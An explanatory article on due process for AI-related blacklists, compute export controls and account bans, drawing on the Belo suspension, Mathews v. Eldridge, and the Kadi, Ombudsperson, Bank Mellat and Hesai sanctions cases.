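# Due process in AI enforcement: compute know-your-customer rules, chip blacklists and access bans

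## Which tools can cut someone off from AI, and what does due process mean here?

Training and running the strongest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips. Many developers rent this computing power, or compute, from cloud providers over the internet because buying the hardware costs so much up front. Most other people use AI through an account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Governments and companies control the supply of chips, cloud computing and accounts, and can refuse a customer any of them. Due process is the set of protections a state owes a party before or after taking something from it: notice, reasons, a chance to reply, an impartial decision, review, and a remedy for mistakes. How far those protections apply to the loss of chips, rented servers or a chatbot account is a fairly new legal question.

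On 17 April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, closed the accounts of Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. More than 60 employees lost access to Claude at once, along with the integrations and conversation histories they used every day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Belo got an email that mentioned the usage policy, named no specific rule, and offered a Google Form as the only way to appeal. Belo executive Patricio Molina wrote that he did not have the "faintest idea" which policy the firm had broken, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. He complained in public, and Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours. A false positive is the only apparent explanation. The incident entry in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes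 the suspension to automated safeguards, though an AI system wrote that summary from press coverage. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the form, the publicity or the company's own checks led it to restore the accounts.

### The tools

Belo lost a subscription, but a company that wants to train its own models can lose access to the hardware. The main decision-maker for hardware is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Advanced chips need a BIS licence before they can go to China and a number of other countries, and the licence can carry terms the buyer doesn't control. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reset the terms for sales to China. Among other conditions, the Federal Register text limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that goes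 to US customers. It also requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" on anyone who uses them remotely. A know-your-customer rule requires a business to identify its customers, assess their risk, and report or refuse some of them.

Unlike a licence decision, which concerns particular goods, the Entity List applies to named parties. Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts a foreign company on it, nobody may send that company controlled US goods or technology without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the list, which covers foreign persons whom the government judges a threat to national security and foreign policy (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The Defense Department keeps a separate public list of "Chinese military companies", the 1260H list,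 which shuts a company out of defence contracts and some other federal money but does not block chip sales.

Companies that could not buy chips could often still rent them abroad. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip capacity. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with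 writing the rule. The agency that issued the rule may therefore not have chosen its contents, which could make it harder to argue with the decision-maker.

Customer checks make private cloud providers do part of the enforcement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that providers should keep records, verify what customers do and sometimes cut them off, much as airlines check passengers and banks check depositors. The Commerce Department had proposed something similar in January 2024. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), providers would collect names, payment details and beneficial owners from foreign customers and report large training runs. The government could use "special measures" to make a provider close an account. Allison and Triolo expected foreign governments to worry about this power "without a clear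 understanding of how such decisions would be made".

The government can also act directly against an AI developer by restricting its models or excluding it from federal work, and it issued such orders against Anthropic in 2026. Developers also ban users, as Anthropic did to Belo.

| Tool | Who decides | Legal basis | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The buyer, for the goods in question |
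| Entity List | BIS | Same act | The listed company, with every supplier of controlled US goods |
| 1260H list | Secretary of Defense | Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 | The listed company and, for defence contracts, firms it controls |
| Limits on rented compute | BIS | Export Control Reform Act, through a rule for a whole class | Customers based in the covered countries, and data centres that serve them |
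| Cloud customer checks | The provider, under government rules | Licence conditions and export rules; the 2024 proposal relied on emergency powers | Any customer who fails the check or looks too risky |
| Order against a developer | A department or the President | Depends on the order, for example export control or procurement law | The developer and everyone who uses its models |
| Provider ban | The AI company | Its terms of service | The account holder, sometimes a whole organisation |

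### The parts of due process

A government can blacklist someone without violating due process. Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, a reference text on US constitutional law, describes the aim of due process as protection against "mistaken or unjustified" losses and its core as notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal.

Each part of due process has a different purpose. Notice tells the party about the decision, and prior notice does so early enough for a reply to matter. Belo got no prior notice, because its email came with the closure. Reasons identify the rule and the facts, so that the party knows what to rebut, and "you broke the usage policy" is hardly a reason. A reply needs someone to read it before the decision becomes hard to change. An impartial decision comes from a person who has no stake in the result and took no part in the accusation. In a review, somebody else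 reconsiders the decision, ideally someone outside the body that made it. A remedy undoes as much of the harm as possible by restoring the account, taking the name off the list, or paying for the loss. Belo got its accounts back after 15 hours, which is a remedy of sorts.

Under US law, a party can claim these protections against the federal government only if it stands to lose "liberty" or "property". Courts read both words fairly broadly, and companies count as persons for this purpose.

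### How much process is enough?

Nobody gets every protection in its fullest form every time. American courts decide how much a party should get by weighing three things, and the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrongful loss, and the probable value of an added or different safeguard;
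3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

In 1972 a state agency sent Eldridge, a disabled worker, a questionnaire and consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist. It told him it had tentatively concluded that his disability was over, and his benefits ended after he replied in writing. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a full evidentiary hearing first, with witnesses and oral argument, because the Supreme Court had required one for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970.

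The Court ruled against Eldridge. He would receive full back payment if he won his appeal, so his interest was limited to the income he missed while he waited. The Court conceded that the wait exceeded a year and that the hardship might be significant, but disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. To assess the risk of error, the justices looked at the evidence, which in these cases is mostly medical reports that a worker can contest in writing. The agency had already disclosed its reasoning and opened the file to the worker's representative. The justices weighed these factors against the cost to the government of extra hearings and of benefits paid in the meantime to people who did not qualify.

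In Mathews v. Eldridge, the two sides offered error rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same system. The higher rate counted only reconsideration decisions that people had appealed, while the lower was the share of all benefit denials that were reversed after a hearing. The Court treated neither as controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. It is similarly hard to estimate how many names on a blacklist are wrong from the success rate of challenges, because the parties with the best cases are probably the most likely to sue.

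In an invented example, a start-up in Pittsburgh with fourteen staff trains models that read chest X-rays and rents all its compute from one cloud provider. One of its investors shares a name with somebody on a government list. A federal agency orders the provider to close the account, and the provider does so that night.

The reasoning about back payment fits this firm badly because the agency can reopen the account but can't restore a training run that stopped halfway or bring back a hospital that signed with a competitor in the meantime. This favors process before the closure. But nobody at the firm is struggling to meet basic needs, and if the order binds only one provider, the firm can rent compute elsewhere within days. If every provider checks the same list, it can't, and its interest in keeping access becomes much stronger.

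The risk of error is high, and errors are easy to correct. A passport copy and a share register would clear up a mistaken name, so the firm needs to know the reason for the decision and have a chance to send those two documents. An oral hearing would add almost nothing. The firm would need more process if the agency alleged that it secretly trained models for a foreign army, because that charge would depend on disputed testimony and perhaps on secret evidence.

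The government's interest is partly in avoiding paperwork but mainly in avoiding delay. In a hypothetical year, an agency orders 1,000 closures, 50 of them by mistake, and a week's notice with a written reply would catch 30 of the mistakes. If each wrongful closure causes a $400,000 loss, notice saves $12 million. Letters and staff time cost $3,000 a case, or $3 million in total, which leaves a net gain of $9 million. A single warned customer could erase that gain by using the week to do more than $9 million of damage. The result therefore depends mostly on how likely such a customer is, and usually only the agency has evidence about that.

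Courts do not calculate the balance this way. The U.S. Supreme Court warned in the same opinion that these cases involve more than weighing budgets against claimants' interests, and it gives "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures are fair. It has never used the three factors to decide how impartial the decision-maker must be. Still, the balance seems to favour giving the Pittsburgh firm a few days' notice and a chance to reply in writing, unless the agency can give a specific reason to act faster.

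### Three ways it goes wrong

The Pittsburgh closure, which began with a name match, is a mild example of arbitrary listing. A listing (or designation) is an official decision to put a party on a public list that carries legal penalties. It is arbitrary when the evidence does not support it, when it falls outside the legal criteria, or when the authority never discloses enough for anyone to judge whether it is justified.

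The start-up itself did nothing, and its trouble came from an investor. Penalties can spread in this way to a target's owners, subsidiaries, relatives, customers and suppliers. In September 2025, BIS extended export restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but it later suspended that rule, currently until 10 January 2027. Commercial decisions can have a similar effect. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models on 12 November because of Cursor's acquisition by SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). That decision affects Cursor's customers, who had no part in the deal.

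Another tool is the unreviewable denial, a refusal that nobody outside the refusing body can examine. It need not involve a list. A provider may turn a customer away without giving a reason, or drop a whole group of lawful customers because checking them costs more than losing them, a practice bankers call de-risking. An internal appeal helps only somewhat. For example, Anthropic's help page gives organisations on hold a "Request a review" button, which sends the case back to the company's own Safeguards team.

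### What sanctions can and cannot teach

Targeted sanctions freeze the money of named people and organisations, or bar others from dealing with them. They are the obvious precedent for AI blacklists, partly because more than two decades of lawsuits by listed parties have left a record of what went wrong and which reforms followed. Allison and Triolo also noted that the 2024 cloud proposal relied on the law behind the US sanctions system, the International Economic Emergency Powers Act of the 1970s.

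The best evidence that the comparison holds in court is *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in August 2026. The Defense Department had placed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on the 1260H list. The judges applied the procedure they had worked out for alleged terrorist organisations in 2001 and 2010, seeing "no basis for deviating" from it for a technology company. Under that procedure, the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it.

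A bank can release a frozen balance years later with most of its value intact, but a company cannot recover compute it was unable to use last spring, and its rivals have trained newer models since. Under *Mathews*, this strengthens the case for a hearing beforehand. The government also has less need for surprise. An account holder who hears of a coming freeze can empty the account in an afternoon, while a chip buyer with a week's warning can rush an order but cannot stockpile a year of computing. On the other hand, a freeze can leave a person unable to pay rent, and few refusals of compute are as harsh.

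Some AI controls also make no accusation against a particular party, which is what sanctions procedure exists to test. The November 2026 rule covers companies because of where they or their parents are headquartered. A covered firm has no charge of misconduct to rebut and can dispute little more than where it is headquartered or who owns it.

The comparison is weakest where a private company makes the decision. The constitutional guarantee of due process limits governments, so Belo could not have used it against Anthropic and had only its contract and ordinary commercial law. Cloud customer checks fall in between, because the provider refuses the customer but does so to avoid a government penalty. If the customer sues, the agency may argue that the provider made the choice, and the provider may argue that it was only following the law.

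## How did UN and European sanctions lists come to need reasons and review?

The UN Security Council first put sanctions on a named individual in April 2000. During the 1990s it had mostly imposed embargoes on whole countries or on their oil, and the embargo on Iraq caused so much hardship among ordinary Iraqis that diplomats wanted a narrower tool. Switzerland, Germany and Sweden hosted talks between 1998 and 2002 on how to freeze particular people's money and stop them travelling. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* traces what followed (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026). Participants in the Swiss meetings never formally discussed the rights of the people targeted, and a senior UN official later said that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials had assumed that the targets would be politicians and their circle.

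### A list with no way off

Resolution 1267, which the Security Council adopted in October 1999, led to the sanctions list that later drew many court challenges. It imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden, and set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to run them. The first person listed was the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. In December 2000 another resolution extended the sanctions to bin Laden and Al-Qaida.

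A state that wanted to list someone sent the name to the committee, which added it if no other member objected within a short time, in the early years as little as 48 hours. The proposing state did not have to show its evidence, much of which came from intelligence services, and the other members rarely had information of their own to check it against. Nobody told the person beforehand or offered a hearing. Every UN member state then had to freeze any of the person's assets it could reach and refuse the person entry.

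The committee had no procedure for requests to leave the list. Removing a name required the consent of all fifteen members, so the state that had proposed a name could keep it there for as long as that state sat on the committee. This mattered little while the list was short and consisted mostly of Taliban officials. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the committee quickly added names, including businessmen, charities and a group of Swedish citizens of Somali origin, whose case Sweden took up.

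In 2002 the UN sanctions committee introduced its first procedure for requesting removal from the list. A listed person could ask the government of his country of residence or citizenship to raise the matter with the state that had proposed him. If the two governments agreed, they could ask the committee to reconsider the listing. The procedure did not help anyone whose own government disliked him or wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States.

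### Kadi

In October 2001 the UN added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, to its sanctions list. The EU carries out UN sanctions through its own regulations, which bind banks in every member state, and it added his name to one within days. Kadi sued in the EU's courts, saying that he had nothing to do with terrorism and that nobody had told him what he was supposed to have done.

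He lost in 2005. The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, reasoned that the UN Charter obliges states to carry out the Security Council's decisions and ranks that duty above their other treaties, so a European judge who struck down the freeze would be overruling the Council.

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that ruling in September 2008. The judges avoided a conflict with the Charter by reviewing only the EU regulation that imposed the freeze in Europe. They had no power over the UN resolution behind it, but every EU regulation must respect fundamental rights, even one that carries out a UN resolution. The EU had never told Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and no court could check the decision. The judges did not find Kadi innocent, and they left the freeze in place for three months so the EU could fix the procedure.

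Within the three months, the European Commission, the EU's executive, obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, received his comments, and relisted him in a regulation dated 28 November 2008 (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Commission v Kadi*, 2013). Kadi sued again, and in September 2010 the General Court annulled the new listing too. It found most of the allegations too vague to answer, and the Commission had disclosed no evidence for them. The Commission, the Council of the EU (where the member governments sit) and the United Kingdom all appealed.

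The UN committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after eleven years, while the appeal was still pending. It acted on the recommendation of the UN Ombudsperson, a post created after he first sued. The Court of Justice gave its final judgment on 18 July 2013, but by then he could win only a ruling that the listing had been unlawful.

That judgment is still the fullest statement of what Europe requires. The authority must give the person reasons specific enough to answer. In a case that starts at the UN, this means at least the committee's summary, according to *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release* (2013) from Carter-Ruck, the London law firm that acted for Kadi. The authority must also let the person comment and must examine the comments carefully. If the person goes to court, the judges check whether the listing has a "sufficiently solid factual basis", which Carter-Ruck's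 *ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi's EU listing* explains as evidence supporting at least one of the reasons. The authority need not hand over its whole file, but what it produces must support the reason it relies on. If it produces nothing, the judges disregard that reason.

The court then applied the test to Kadi. One allegation, that firms he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists, was too vague because it named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. The others were specific enough for him to answer, and he had answered them. The General Court had faulted the Commission for withholding evidence. The judges disagreed because, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains, the Commission held only the UN's summary. They found that none of the reasons justified listing him and upheld the annulment.

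For more than eleven years, through two rounds of litigation, the EU had defended a decision without ever having seen the evidence for it. A cloud provider that closes an account because the customer's name appears on a government list is in much the same position as the Commission, because it can repeat the accusation but cannot test the customer's reply.

The strictness of the 2013 test depends on the listing. An authority can make five allegations, fail to support four, and still win if the fifth is serious enough to justify the listing by itself. But it needs some evidence for the fifth and can't rely on another body's word.

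### From a mailbox to an Ombudsperson

By the mid-2000s, Security Council members feared that European states would stop enforcing UN sanctions if their own courts ordered them to, and that other regions would follow. The reforms came in small steps, several of them just before or after a court ruling.

In December 2006, while Kadi's first appeal was pending, Resolution 1730 created the Focal Point for De-listing, an office in the UN Secretariat to which listed people could write directly, without a government's help. The office forwarded requests to the relevant sanctions committee. It judged only whether a repeat request contained anything new, not whether the person belonged on the list.

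European courts had been asking for a fair hearing and an effective remedy, and an office that only forwarded petitions provided neither. In December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's first victory, Resolution 1904 created the Office of the Ombudsperson for the 1267 list alone. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, meets the petitioner, and writes the committee a report recommending whether to keep or remove the name. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost was the first Ombudsperson.

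At first the committee could ignore Prost's recommendations as Ombudsperson, because removing a name still took the agreement of all fifteen members. She proposed a change, and in 2011 Resolution 1989 reversed the rule. Since then, a recommendation to delist takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name. A single state that objected could previously block a removal indefinitely. Now it must persuade the other fourteen members or, within the 60 days, ask for the question to go to the full Security Council, where keeping the name would take nine votes and no veto. The committee has never overturned a recommendation, so Biersteker and van den Herik call the Ombudsperson an effective remedy in practice, though not in law, since the Council can still overrule her.

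By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, of which the committee had granted 72 and refused 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 entities off the list. The committee removed at least one more name through the same process on 9 June 2025, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

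The two-thirds success rate is high, but it has fallen. In August 2018 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) counted 57 petitions granted and 17 refused, a success rate of 77%. Subtracting those figures from the 2025 totals leaves 15 granted and 16 refused over the next six and a half years. The most likely explanation is that the weakest listings, many of them made hastily after September 2001, were removed first, and that more of the later petitioners faced substantial evidence. Some were also petitioning for a second time.

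The success rate also can't be used to count mistaken listings, because the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today and does not review the original decision. A man who raised money for Al-Qaida in 1999 and cut his ties long ago can leave the list by this route, as can a man whom the committee confused with somebody else. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) adds that a petitioner's answers may reveal that the original information never showed a sufficient link, which it considers unsurprising because the committee had heard only one side when it listed him.

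The same report gives the dates of two complete cases:

| Stage | Yassine Chekkouri | Unnamed petitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Petition goes to the committee | 23 June 2023 | 26 May 2023 |
| Ombudsperson finishes gathering information | 23 December 2023 | 26 November 2023 |
| Report goes to the committee | 23 April 2024 | 26 March 2024 |
| Ombudsperson presents the report | 21 June 2024 | 5 July 2024 |
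| Committee decides | 23 August 2024, delisted | 5 July 2024, kept on the list |
| Petitioner receives a redacted report | 6 September 2024 | 18 July 2024 |

Each petition took thirteen to fourteen months to decide. Petitioners stay under sanctions throughout. Chekkouri spent the last nine weeks waiting for the committee's decision after the Ombudsperson presented the report on him, roughly the 60 days that the 2011 rule allows.

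Petitioners can now see much more than Kadi could. Until 2024 they received a summary of the Ombudsperson's reasoning. Under Resolution 2734, adopted that June, they receive the report itself, with security-sensitive passages removed, whether they win or lose. The Ombudsperson also sees secret material that is withheld from petitioners, under 22 standing arrangements with governments and one ad hoc arrangement. These arrangements depend on goodwill, and in the two cases that finished between March and September 2024, seven states did not reply to requests for information.

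The office is also fragile. It sits inside the UN Secretariat, and Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson at the time of both reports, complained that it still lacked full control over its own staff and administration. He also reminded governments not to "influence or coax" him towards a result. By March 2025 the UN was so short of cash that he could not travel to interview one petitioner, and the committee had to extend the case by two months. That month he announced that he would resign, effective 1 October 2025. He had argued that one reason few listed people apply is that they don't know the office exists.

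The Ombudsperson's office seems to have drawn cases away from the courts. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 50 lawsuits against UN listings that courts concluded between 2000 and 2023. Of the 19 that ended before the office began work in 2010, 18 concerned the 1267 list. None of the 13 since 2017 did. Some courts have declined to hear a case until the person has gone to the Ombudsperson. The drop could have other causes, such as fewer people being added to the list, but people on other lists kept suing.

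### Why the other lists have no Ombudsperson

Most people under UN sanctions today have no access to this office. In 2025, 536 of the 879 names on UN lists (61%) were there for reasons other than counter-terrorism, such as wars in Africa, North Korea's nuclear programme and gang violence in Haiti. Fourteen sanctions programmes cover these names, and requests to be removed from any of them go to the Focal Point.

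The Council had practical reasons to start with only the 1267 list, which had the most names and had led to nearly all the lawsuits. Its members also worried that independent review could disrupt peace talks. In a civil war, the Council may use sanctions as leverage, and it does not want an independent official to remove a warlord's name while a mediator is offering removal in exchange for a ceasefire. For the same reason, it is reluctant to publish exact criteria for removal.

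The mediation argument has merit, but it doesn't cover someone whom a committee listed by mistake, since an innocent person has nothing to trade. Reformers therefore suggested a separate kind of review for armed-conflict lists, adapted to the politics of those lists. At an informal meeting in April 2022, some Council members objected that this would create two classes of protection, and most preferred to extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to every list. That proposal also failed. *Sanctions* (2024), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, attributes this to opposition from some permanent members.

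The compromise was Resolution 2744, which the Council adopted unanimously on 19 July 2024. It gives the Focal Point a procedure much like the Ombudsperson's, with up to four months to collect information, two months of dialogue with the petitioner, and then a confidential report to the committee. But the report may not contain a recommendation, so the 60-day rule does not apply, and a single state on the committee can still keep a name on the list indefinitely. Biersteker and van den Herik fear that this weaker version will come to be seen as the norm, because it serves fourteen programmes while the Ombudsperson serves one.

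Even this procedure was slow to start. The Secretary-General was supposed to appoint the new Focal Point within three months, according to *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (UN Press, 2024). When Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, accepted in January 2026, the post was still empty, largely because the permanent members disagreed about it. The United Nations' *Procedures for delisting* states that the new rules apply only once someone holds the post.

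People on these lists still sue, but a win in one court may change little. The EU's General Court annulled the EU's measures against Aisha Qadhafi, daughter of the former Libyan ruler, in April 2021. The UN kept its travel ban on her until October 2023, when its Libya committee lifted the ban at her request and with the Libyan government's support. Her assets are still frozen.

### Evidence the accused cannot see

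The 2013 Kadi judgment requires evidence, but governments often hold evidence they can't publish without exposing an informer or an intercepted phone line. European courts have tried several ways of using such material without making the hearing a sham.

In closed hearings in the United Kingdom, the judge and the government's lawyers see the secret file, while the accused party and its own lawyers must leave the room. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, stays to argue the party's side but generally cannot discuss the file with the party after reading it. If the file places a company director at a meeting with an arms buyer in Dubai on 3 March, he may have hospital records for that day. But the advocate can't ask him where he was, and he doesn't know that the date matters.

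The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, addressed this problem in 2009 in *A and Others v United Kingdom*, a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. It ruled that a detainee must be told enough about the allegations to give the special advocate useful instructions. The state could keep its sources secret, but it could not rely mainly on secret material if it told the detainee only generalities. Britain's highest court adopted the rule four months later for suspects under house curfews. Lawyers call this minimum a "gist". In the Dubai example, "you have links to weapons buyers" would not be enough, but "you met a weapons buyer in the Gulf in early March" probably would be, because the director could check his diary. If the government decides that even a gist would reveal too much, it can withhold the gist, but it must then argue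 its case without that allegation.

The duty depends on what is at stake. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal applied it to a bank that the Treasury had cut off from the London market. A year later, in *Home Office v Tariq*, the UK Supreme Court refused it to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. He was claiming compensation, and his liberty was not at stake. It isn't obvious whether the duty would cover a company that had lost its compute, though the bank is the closer match.

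The EU's courts have no special advocates. Under the Kadi judgment, the judges themselves examine the secret material and decide whether the security objection to disclosing it is genuine. If it isn't, the authority must disclose the material or stop relying on it. If it is, the judges look for a compromise, such as a summary, and can give the evidence less weight because the party had no chance to answer it. In 2015 the General Court added a similar procedure to its rules.

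The EU has mostly avoided the problem of secret evidence. The secrets belong to national intelligence services or to allies such as the United States, which are reluctant to send files to a court in Luxembourg. The Council of the EU therefore bases most listings on newspaper articles, company registers and other public sources. Listed people can answer this evidence more easily, but a listing can depend heavily on a press report that may be wrong.

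### One bank among many

The bank in the 2010 ruling was Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank. In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered every financial firm in Britain to stop dealing with it, saying it had provided banking services to people involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury issued the order on a Friday without warning the bank, and it took effect the following Monday. The UK Supreme Court gave two judgments on the bank's appeal on 19 June 2013, a month before the final ruling in Kadi.

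The government wanted the justices to read a secret judgment from a lower court, and the UK Supreme Court (2013) decided by six to three that it had the power to hold a closed hearing. The dissenters thought such a hearing was contrary to the basic right to a fair trial and that Parliament had not clearly authorised one in that court. The justices held the closed hearing and read the judgment. Lord Neuberger, the court's President, then wrote that there had been no point in seeing it, because nothing in it could have affected the result. He urged lawyers to be much slower to make such requests. This is a single example, but an unusually clear one, because the same judges heard the claim that the secret judgment mattered and then checked it.

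In the other judgment, the bank won by six votes to three on the lack of notice and by five to four on the substance of the order (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2013).

On notice, Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, started from the old common-law duty to warn a person and hear him before using a harsh power against him (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, 2013). He accepted that the duty depends on circumstances. Here the order was formally addressed to British financial firms, but its target was one bank, which would lose its London business and might not get it back for years. Asking one bank for its comments would have been easy. The Treasury also relied on specific factual claims about the bank's customers, and the bank knew more than anyone about most of those claims. Almost all of this reasoning would apply to an order telling cloud providers to drop a named customer.

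Under EU law, an authority may freeze a person's assets without warning when it first lists them, because a warning would give them time to move the money. It must send its reasons at the same time or immediately afterwards. Once the money is frozen, surprise is no longer necessary, so the authority must disclose any new evidence and hear the person before it decides to keep them on the list.

The other ground was that the Treasury had singled out one bank. It had told Parliament that Bank Mellat had a particular connection with the weapons programme, but in court it argued that any international bank might unknowingly handle money for the programme and that ordinary controls could not reliably prevent this. Lord Sumption reasoned that, if so, Bank Mellat was no more dangerous than the other Iranian banks that were still free to trade in London. He called the difference in treatment "an arbitrary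 and irrational distinction", in a passage that Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* reproduces. Singling out one bank also made the order less effective, because customers could move to another Iranian bank.

The four dissenters on this point would have given ministers more freedom. According to a summary published by The National Archives, they thought there were good reasons for leaving the other banks out, and that it did not matter if the government's explanation had changed since the debate in Parliament. Governments often start with one target and add others later, and a rule against singling out could push them to sanction everyone at once. But the majority's ruling still lets a government pick one firm if it can say what is different about that firm. The Treasury had a reason when it went to Parliament but had dropped it by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

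The bank then sued for damages of more than a billion dollars, and the Treasury settled in 2019. Few listed parties get anything like that. The EU's courts awarded Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company that the EU had listed without evidence, only €50,000 for harm to its reputation and nothing for the business it said it had lost.

### What happens after a listing falls

Winning an annulment in the EU's courts often does not get a person or company off the sanctions list. When the General Court annuls a sanctions regulation, the annulment takes effect only after the time for an appeal has run out, a little over two months. In that time, the Council of the EU can relist them for different reasons, and the new listing is lawful until someone successfully challenges it.

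Three Iranian cases show the pattern:

| Company | General Court annuls | Council relists | Result of the second challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines | September 2013 | November 2013 | Company loses, 2017 |
| National Iranian Tanker Company | July 2014 | February 2015 | Company loses, 2017 |
| Bank Tejarat | January 2015 | April 2015 | Company loses, 2017 |

In the shipping line's case, the Council widened the legal criteria for listing and then applied the new criteria to the company, and the courts accepted this. In April 2024 the General Court annulled the first year of sanctions against the Russian bankers Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, but they stayed on the list because the Council had already renewed their listings and the ruling did not cover that renewal.

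These well-known cases prove that relisting works, but not how often the Council tries it. A percentage would be hard to interpret anyway, because the EU renews its sanctions every six or twelve months, and one person may win a lawsuit over the 2022 sanctions and lose one over the 2023 sanctions. A count of judgments would record one win and one loss, even though the person's bank account stayed frozen throughout. By contrast, the General Court annulled Bank Mellat's EU listing in January 2013, and the bank won again in 2016 after the Council appealed.

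One reading of this history is that the courts taught officials to write better reasons. After each defeat, the lawyers added what the court had found missing, and the same companies ended up under the same sanctions. The 2013 test makes this easier because one supported reason is enough to uphold a listing. The Iranian relistings are the best evidence for this reading, and the EU's habit of collecting press articles also fits it.

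The other reading is that the courts placed real limits on the lists. In 2001 nobody had a way off the UN list, but by March 2025 the Ombudsperson's process had removed 67 people and 28 entities. Better drafting can't easily explain those removals. Security Council members created the office when they did because they feared losing European enforcement. Kadi's case also counts against the cynical view, because the Commission wrote better reasons in 2008 and lost again when no evidence supported them.

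The two readings fit different kinds of listing. Kadi was accused of particular acts, and his listing ended for good when nobody could prove them. The case against the Iranian companies was closer to a description of their business. A national tanker company plainly carries its country's oil, so once the criteria covered firms that support the government, the company had few facts to dispute in its second lawsuit. A court that checks evidence can protect a party against a false accusation, but much less against a broad rule that accurately describes the party. Many AI controls are broad rules of this kind, including the rented-compute rule of November 2026. Blacklists of named companies look more like Kadi's case, provided that the law behind them requires proof of something the company did.

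## What must the US government do before it blacklists a company?

Congress did not tell the Defense Department to warn companies before putting them on the 1260H list, and the department gave no warnings. It listed the drone maker DJI in October 2022, January 2024 and January 2025, each time without notice (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*). In August 2026, four days after ruling on DJI's 2025 listing, the D.C. Circuit held in Hesai's case that the Constitution can require a warning even where Congress has not. The judges took the procedure for that warning from lawsuits that an Iranian opposition group brought over the US terrorism list.

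### From the terrorism list to a wind farm

A 1996 law lets the Secretary of State designate a foreign group as a terrorist organisation. Banks must then freeze its money, its members cannot enter the country, and anyone who knowingly supports it commits a crime. A designated group could go to court, but the judges reviewed only the file the Secretary had put together, which the group had no chance to see or add to beforehand. The State Department designated the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI) in 1997. Two years later it decided that the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which had an office in Washington, was the same organisation under another name.

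Both groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them in 2001 in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*. As the court restated the rule in its Hesai opinion, a Secretary who has tentatively decided to designate a group must notify it, disclose the unclassified material behind the decision, and let it reply, at least in writing. The Secretary can postpone these steps only by showing why early notice to this particular group would harm security or foreign policy. The court left both groups on the list while the department went through the new procedure, and the department designated them again that October.

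In 2008 the PMOI asked to come off the list, arguing that it had given up violence, that it had handed its weapons to American forces in Iraq, and that Britain had just delisted it. The Secretary accepted its submissions but refused the request, and the group saw the unclassified part of her file only after the refusal. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled that this was too late, because the group could not rebut material it had not seen. The judges again left the name on the list in the meantime. After almost two years without a new decision, the court gave the department four months to make one. Secretary Hillary Clinton removed the group in September 2012.

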